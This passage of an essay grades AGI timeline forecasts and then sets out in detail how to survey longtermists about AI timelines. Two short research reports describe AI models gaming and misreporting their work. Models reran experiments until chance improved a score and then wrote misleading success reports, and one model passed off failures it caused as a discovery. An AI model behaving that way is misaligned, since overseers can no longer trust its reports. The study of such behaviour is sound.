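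These two estimates aren't strictly comparable. The August grading left out some older predictions, including one of the scenario's clearer misses, a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (the best model got 74.5%). It also left out the predictions about computing power in late 2025, most of which had been on pace. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The forecasters preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

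Revenue has been higher than the scenario predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. AI has sped up software research less than predicted, mostly because the forecasters now think the speedup in early 2025 was smaller than they had assumed. Their biggest error was about public attention to AI, at least on the survey measure they chose. They also called the scenario's section on mid-2026 "more of a miss", because China does not appear to have merged its AI projects into a national effort.

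The *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario and put actual progress at 75% of the predicted pace. That result isn't especially flattering, because a somewhat slower scenario would have done better. *AI 2027* was too fast by a factor of 1.33, while a rival scenario running at 60% of its speed would have been too slow by a factor of 1.25. Any rival between 56% (0.75²) and 100% of the scenario's speed would have beaten it, and anything slower than 56% would have done worse. The record so far therefore favours fairly short forecasts over both the very shortest and the long ones. The team's own medians were also later than the scenario's dates.

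### The mathematics forecast

The largest known miss is about 28 years. In December 2024, AI researchers forecast that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems (seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize). By late November 2026, *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) listed two Millennium Prize Problems, the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, among those that mathematicians had resolved with substantial help from AI.

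Some of the researchers' forecasts were closer. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents expected AI to reach several milestones by 2028, including fine-tuning a language model without human help. AI agents were already running training experiments of that kind in 2026.

Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus (2024) came much closer on mathematics. Their median date for AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem was December 2033, and they gave a 39% chance of it happening before 2030. Their question was also stricter, because the AI had to work independently and its proof had to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

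But short timelines did not guarantee a good forecast here either. Todd, who took AGI by 2030 seriously, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted the breakthrough. He did so in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

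### Forecasts that came too early

People who run AI companies have often been too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included three from company leaders:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025
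- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025

The site focuses on the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. Todd is less critical, and thinks that someone who expected a result in six to 18 months when company leaders promised it within six would have done pretty well.

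The best-known essay to predict AGI by 2027, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), has a mixed record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rated three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track and four as still open or too early to grade. It rated the prediction that open-source models would fade as clearly wrong.

The economy has changed much less than benchmark scores. As of October 2026, Todd saw no large effects on GDP or employment. This doesn't count much against longtermists' forecasts, because he and most other forecasters had expected none by then, but it means nobody has yet shown they can predict when such effects will begin.

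AI has also struggled to do research projects on its own, though forecasts with the earliest dates usually assume that it will soon automate AI research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 GPU hours each and asked them to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

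OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for how much its technique slowed training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and then wrote misleading reports of their success. Two newer models also fell short of the human result, even though they had probably memorised the paper that reported it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found similar results on two unpublished research questions. Their agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions.

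Owen and Bye tested a single task and describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Their result is also compatible with METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate. A tool can make researchers much faster long before it can replace them, but forecasts of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 will be correct only if AI goes from one to the other within about a year.

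### From benchmarks to jobs

Good benchmark forecasts show that a group understands how fast AI is improving. An AGI date also depends on how much improvement is still needed:

years until AGI = distance remaining / pace

Ignoring differences between definitions, the summit's leaders put AGI about seven years away and the LEAP experts put it 24 years away. Suppose we measure the remaining distance to AGI in years of progress at AI's actual pace. One hypothetical panelist might think the distance is 12 years but expect half the actual pace, while another might have the pace right but think the distance is 24 years. Both would forecast AGI in 2050. If they then learned the actual pace, the first would change their forecast to 2038 and the second would keep theirs at 2050.

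Real forecasters differ in this way. Epoch AI notes that Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagreed about AGI largely because Erdil thought benchmarks were a poorer guide to AGI, and less because he expected lower scores. The panel's benchmark forecasts were clearly too low, so many of its members probably resemble the first panelist and ought to move their dates earlier. Nobody knows how much earlier, because a median doesn't show which of the two mistakes, if either, affected it.

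There are good reasons to think human-level AI is further away than benchmark scores suggest. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that benchmark makers rarely check whether a high score correlates with the ability they want to measure, and that solutions leak into the training data of later models. AI now answers nearly all of FrontierMath's standard questions, but *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that by the autumn AI had solved, alone or with human help, only ten of the project's 49 open research problems.

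Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI on work from their own organisation, Epoch AI, such as planning research and designing graphics. The best models met 65% of the standards expected of a human employee, but somebody would still have had to reject or repair every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues suggest this explains why the economic effects of AI lag behind. AI that does two thirds of a task well saves some time, but the employer still needs the employee. The effects could then arrive quite suddenly, as AI passes the required standard on one task after another. It has already done so for basic charts, which Epoch AI now partly automates.

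AI has also progressed faster at some kinds of work than others. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, timelines lengthened during 2025 because training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, hadn't made models much better at messier tasks. Most forecasts that people can score today are about checkable tasks, and almost none are about physical work, which the summit's definition includes. Early forecasts about physical work have a poor record. For example, many people in the car industry were far too optimistic about self-driving between 2017 and 2022.

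Sceptics can take this argument too far. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have treated AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem as a sign that it was time to panic. He objects to people who dismiss each achievement once it happens and say that only the next one would count. Someone who said in advance that solving such a problem would be evidence that AGI was near should now think that AGI is closer, not only that progress is faster. The 2024 researchers put that achievement three decades away, so it would be strange if their dates for human-level AI stayed the same.

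## How to sample longtermist forecasters

No survey appears to have asked a random sample of longtermists when they expect human-level AI. Anyone planning one would first have to decide whose opinion they want, because surveying everyone with longtermist views requires a different list of people than surveying AI safety staff.

### Choosing the population

A survey of all longtermists would fit the claim people usually want to make, that "longtermists expect AI in about seven years". But no list records who holds longtermist beliefs, so the organisers would have to sample a wider group, such as active effective altruists and people who work on existential risk, and pick out the longtermists by their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics* reports that 51% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey rated a long-term cause at least as highly as any other. At that rate, the organisers would need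 almost 800 completed surveys to hear from 400 longtermists. The question about longtermism should come after the questions about AI, so that it can't influence the answers to them.

People who work on AI safety are easier to find, because their jobs are mostly public. A funder who wants to know whether organisations are planning around their own staff's expectations would sample this group. Some of them aren't longtermists, but the same question about beliefs would separate them from those who are.

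A third option is to sample people with a forecasting record, which makes sense if the aim is an accurate date rather than a representative picture of opinion. The organisers would need to set the entry rule, such as a minimum number of scored forecasts, before looking at anyone's AGI forecast. Otherwise they could easily end up choosing people whose forecasts they like.

The most useful design would sample longtermists generally, with enough AI workers and experienced forecasters to report those groups separately.

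### Who is missing from each list

A sampling frame is the list from which the organisers draw their sample. They can use five kinds of list, each of which leaves out people who might well have different timelines.

| Sampling frame | Who is on it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conference attendees | People who applied, got in and could travel | Rejected applicants, people short of time or money, people who dislike such events |
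| EA Survey respondents | Volunteers who saw a link to the survey | Less engaged people, people who avoid surveys |
| EA Forum accounts | Anyone who ever registered, including people who have since left | People who read without an account or prefer other sites |
| Staff and grantee lists | People paid to work on longtermist causes | Students, donors, volunteers, people with ordinary jobs |
| Forecasting platforms | People who enjoy making forecasts | Most longtermists |

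The share of longtermists in a sample depends a good deal on which list a survey recruits from. In the 2020 EA Survey, 57% of the people who arrived through the EA Forum put a long-term cause highest, compared with 25% of those who arrived through Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity. The 25% is rough because only 37 people came through Giving What We Can, but a survey based on either list alone would misrepresent the movement.

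Some people are on hardly any list that a survey could sample from. From 2013 to 2017, one commenter on the EA Survey was a committed effective altruist who donated and sometimes read about the subject but had no contact with the community.

A random survey of the general public would have to be very large to reach enough longtermists. In a survey of about 6,000 Americans, only about 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and no more than three seemed to have any real involvement in it. At three per 6,000, finding 400 people involved in effective altruism would mean surveying 800,000.

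A practical way to sample longtermist forecasters is to merge several lists, remove duplicates and sample from the result. If the organisers sampled each list separately, well-connected people would be more likely to be invited because they are on more lists. Someone on three lists, each sampled at 10%, would have a 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% chance of an invitation, compared with 10% for someone on one list. Groups that can't share their members' addresses could send the invitations themselves, and respondents could report which lists they are on so that analysts can correct for the overlap.

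### Random sampling within groups

The EA Survey takes whoever responds to its links, and Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes it as a mixture of convenience sampling and snowball sampling, in which people pass the survey on. With random sampling from a list, the organisers know each person's chance of selection and invite fewer people, so they can spend more time and money persuading each one to answer. Rethink Priorities suggested sampling randomly from groups that are broadly representative of the movement, with much stronger incentives than usual.

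The organisers should first divide the merged list into strata (groups sampled separately) by whether people work on AI and how engaged they are with the movement. Engagement matters because highly engaged respondents to the 2024 EA Survey favoured longtermist causes more than less engaged ones did. The organisers can estimate it roughly from conference and forum records before surveying anyone.

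The required number of answers depends on how precise the median needs to be. Suppose the organisers want 95% confidence that the sample median is within five percentile ranks of the true one, so that it falls between the 45th and 55th percentiles of everyone's dates. Half the population is below the median, and 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 standard errors, so

*n*₀ = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384

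If the whole population is small, fewer answers are enough. For a population of *N* people,

*n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1) / *N*)

which is about 278 when *N* is 1,000.

Five percentile ranks cover more years when people disagree more. About half of the summit's leaders chose a year from 2031 to 2035, or roughly ten percentile ranks per year, so five ranks would be about six months. AI researchers disagreed much more in 2023. Their median wait for HLMI was 20 years and the 85th percentile was 50 years, so five ranks in that range would be about four years.

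Reporting each stratum separately takes more answers. For a community of 4,000 people, 1,000 of whom work on AI, the same formula gives 278 AI workers and 341 others, or 619 people in total. The combined figure would be accurate to about four ranks.

These figures count completed answers, so the organisers need to send more invitations than that. Informal polls have suggested that 30% to 50% of fairly engaged effective altruists take the EA Survey, although only 19% of Giving What We Can's members took the 2018 one. With a 40% response rate, the organisers would need to invite about 695 of the 1,000 AI workers. With the 15% that AI Impacts achieved among AI researchers, they would need to invite 1,853, which exceeds the 1,000 in the field. For a small field, it is often simplest to invite everyone and put the effort into reminders.

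Response rates from employer lists can be much lower than 15%. Rethink Priorities got only seven answers when it sent a short version of its 2024 leaders' survey to other organisations in the movement.

### Weighting the answers

People who work on AI are probably more willing than others to answer questions about it. Suppose that 73% of AI workers expect AGI by 2035, compared with 45% of everybody else, and that AI workers supply three quarters of the answers:

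0.75 × 73% + 0.25 × 45% = 66%

If AI workers are really only a quarter of the population, the correct figure is

0.25 × 73% + 0.75 × 45% = 52%

The raw sample makes AGI by 2035 look like a fairly strong majority view, when opinion is almost evenly split. To correct this, analysts weight each AI worker's answer by 0.25 / 0.75, or one third, and everyone else's by 0.75 / 0.25, or three. To find the median, they sort the dates and add up the weights until they reach half the total.

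The correction makes the result less precise, because a few people end up counting for a lot. The effective sample size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

A survey with 400 answers, 300 of them from AI workers, would have the precision of only 400² / 933 ≈ 171 answers, so it is better to invite the right mix of people from the start.

To correct for several traits, analysts usually use raking. They adjust the weights until the sample matches the population on one trait, such as occupation, then do the same for the next, such as age. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so they repeat the cycle until the sample matches on all the traits. Murphy and colleagues used raking to weight the LEAP panel. Analysts could do the same for a merged list of longtermists, but only for traits the list records.

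### Reaching people who are on no list

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they study drug users or sex workers, and they often use respondent-driven sampling. As *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method* (2010) explains, researchers start with a few people called seeds, who take the survey and receive coupons, usually three, to pass on to acquaintances in the same population. Each new participant gets coupons too, and recruitment continues until the sample is large enough.

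People with many acquaintances are more likely to receive a coupon, so each participant also reports how many members of the population they know. The estimated share who expect AGI by 2035 is then

Σ(*zᵢ* / *dᵢ*) / Σ(1 / *dᵢ*)

where *dᵢ* is the number of people that participant *i* knows, and *zᵢ* is 1 if the participant expects AGI by 2035 and 0 if not. Suppose two participants who know 20 longtermists each say yes, while two who know ten and five say no. The raw share is 50%, but the weighted share is

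(0.05 + 0.05) / (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 25%

Respondent-driven sampling can reach people whom other methods miss. *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (2010) describes a case in Fortaleza, Brazil, where it gave a much higher estimate of the proportion of lower-class men among men who have sex with men than earlier surveys that recruited at particular times and places. Researchers thought the new estimate was better. A survey that recruits longtermists at conferences and on forums could similarly miss those who use neither.

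But the correction only works under demanding assumptions:

- a chain of acquaintances connects everybody in the population
- acquaintance is mutual
- participants report accurately how many members they know
- they choose whom to recruit at random from those they know
- the chains are long enough for the choice of seeds to stop mattering
- the sample is small compared with the population

Longtermists would violate several of these assumptions. They might pass the link to whichever friend is most interested in AI. They would also find it hard to count their contacts. Avery, Macpherson and colleagues (2021) found in *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* that the reported numbers are imprecise for people with more than 15 contacts, and someone who has worked in AI safety for years may know hundreds of people. *The Sensitivity of Respondent-driven Sampling Method*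 also lists an assumption that each participant recruits just one other person. Giving each participant three coupons violates this by design.

It would be a particular problem if friends had similar timelines. Gile and Handcock (2009), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, simulated networks of 1,000 people, 20% of whom had an infection, and drew samples of 500. The estimates were biased when the seeds were all infected or all uninfected, and the bias grew when people mostly knew others with the same infection status. Even with unbiased seeds, stronger clustering multiplied the variance by 3.5. They also found that sampling a large fraction of the population can cause substantial bias, which might happen in a field of 1,100 people.

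The results can be very imprecise. *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)* cites simulations on 85 known networks in which the variance was typically five to ten times that of simple random sampling. Matching the precision of a simple random sample of 384 would then take about 1,900 to 3,800 people, a large part of a movement with roughly 10,000 active members. *Our health counts*, a study of Inuit adults in Ottawa, assumed it would need only twice as many people as a simple random sample.

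Gile and Handcock describe a test that is more encouraging for a survey that would spread online. Undergraduates at a large university recruited each other by email, and the study reached 159 of about 13,000 students. Most of its confidence intervals contained the true values, even though students did not choose recruits at random. Rethink Priorities has considered the method for the EA Survey but thought that, even with the adjustments, it might add more bias than it removed.

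Respondent-driven sampling is probably best as a small supplement to a random sample. The seeds could come from the random sample, since Gile and Handcock found no appreciable bias when seeds were random with respect to infection. Each recruit would report which of the merged lists they are on. If only 5% were on none, the lists would probably be good enough, but 40% would be a serious warning that they miss too many people.

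### The questionnaire

The survey should use at least two definitions of human-level AI and randomly assign one to each respondent. The summit's definition (more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy) would allow a comparison with the leaders, and HLMI would allow one with AI researchers. Because assignment is random, a large difference between the groups' dates would almost certainly come from the wording.

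The survey should also randomize the question format. Half of the respondents would give the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI. The other half would give their chances for fixed dates, such as the end of 2030, 2035, 2045 and 2060. AI Impacts found a large difference between these formats when it asked researchers about automating the work of retail salespeople. About 85% of those who named a year for a 50% chance chose 2043 or earlier, but only about half of those who gave a percentage for 2043 put it at 50% or more.

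Two definitions and two formats make four versions of the survey. With 619 respondents, each version would get about 155 answers, enough to place its median within roughly eight percentile ranks. Two practices from AI Impacts are worth copying. It kept each respondent in the same format throughout to avoid confusion, and it tested its questions on people who thought aloud as they answered.

Before asking for dates, researchers should ask separately how likely it is that human-level AI will never arrive. Somebody who gives that a 15% chance can't name a year by which human-level AI is 90% likely, and would have to invent one if the form required it. Respondents should also be able to choose a range such as "after 2060" instead of an exact year. The instructions should specify whether to count the chance that a war, a catastrophe or a government ban delays AI.

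Respondents would then answer the 50% question twice. They would first give the date their own reasoning supports, setting aside what other forecasters think, and then the date they believe after weighing other people's opinions. They could also name the people or models that influenced them most. If the first set of dates were widely spread and the second tightly bunched around a well-known forecast, the agreement would come largely from deference. Asking twice won't fully separate reasoning from deference, since most people learned their arguments from the same few writers.

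Asking respondents to forecast a few results for the next 12 months, such as benchmark scores or company revenue, would give them the track record that the summit's leaders lack.

### Getting people to answer

Every respondent should get the same payment, whatever their opinion or seniority, and be able to donate it to charity. At the $50 that AI Impacts offered, 619 responses would cost about $31,000.

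The organisers could add prizes for accuracy on the short-range questions. LEAP uses proper scoring rules, under which people get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Prizes would do little to encourage accurate forecasts of the AGI date, which may not be settled for decades.

An outside firm could hold the respondents' names and give the analysts only code numbers. This is better than complete anonymity because the organisers could still send reminders and match a person's answers over time. The organisers should promise not to publish individual answers, or averages for groups so small that readers could guess who said what. Otherwise, employees of AI companies might not take part, or might give the date their employer would like.

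An early notice and several reminders will raise the response rate, but people who still don't answer could differ from those who do. The 2020 EA Survey offers some indirect evidence. Among respondents who didn't want to take another survey, 46% put a long-term cause highest, compared with 53% of those willing to take both the next survey and follow-up surveys. Early and late respondents barely differed, at 50% and 51%. These gaps are small, but the comparison leaves out people who never answered.

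The organisers can learn about the others by choosing some of them at random and trying much harder. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 invited people answer. The organisers pick 100 of the remaining 600, offer them $200 and telephone them, and 70 respond. Those 70 then stand for 70% of the non-responders, or 420 people, which leaves 180 of the original 1,000 unaccounted for. Ignoring sampling error, even if all 180 had given very late dates, the true median would be at this point in the weighted answers:

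0.5 / 0.82 ≈ 0.61

If all 180 people who still hadn't answered had given very early dates, the median for the full sample would be at the 39th percentile of the answers received. Before the follow-up, the missing 60% could have put the median anywhere. For most surveys, money would be better spent on this kind of follow-up than on a larger sample.

### Asking the same people again

The organisers should survey the same respondents once or twice a year, as LEAP does, so that they can tell changes of mind from changes in who answered. This would also help measure the selection effect directly, by showing whether people who join the AI safety field already had short timelines or developed them afterwards.

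Panels lose members over time, and most of the loss may come early. Expert completions in LEAP fell 23% between the first and second waves, but only 4% between the second and third. With the same losses, a survey would need about 838 people in its first wave to have 619 in its third. Each wave should also include a random sample of newcomers, or the panel will gradually come to represent the movement as it was when the survey began.

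### What weighting can't fix

Weighting assumes that, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. In the invented example, 45% of respondents outside AI expected AGI by 2035. Suppose that only 40% of the people in that group had responded, and that just 25% of the others expected AGI so soon. The true figure for the group would be

0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 25% = 33%

and the figure for the whole population would be 43% instead of 52%. The weighted survey would still give 52%, and so put the median on the wrong side of 2035. No adjustment for age, job or engagement would reveal the mistake, because the missing people differ in something the organisers never measured, such as how seriously they take AI. Follow-up is the best protection, but it can't reach people who refuse every time.

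Pollsters can check a sample of voters against a census or an election result, but no comparable benchmark exists for longtermists because people disagree about who counts as one. Rethink Priorities quotes estimates of between 4,700 and 13,000 active effective altruists, and perhaps a few hundred thousand on the widest view. If all of the roughly 1,100 people who work on AI safety belong to the movement, they make up 23% of 4,700 and 8% of 13,000. Using the invented percentages for the two groups, the share expecting AGI by 2035 would be 52% in the first case and 47% in the second. The median would therefore fall before or after the end of 2035 depending only on how widely analysts define the movement.

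Who counts as a longtermist depends partly on what the word means, so more data won't settle it. The organisers can publish the median under several definitions, along with the anonymised data where privacy allows, so that readers who prefer another definition can recalculate it. They should choose their definitions before they see the forecasts.
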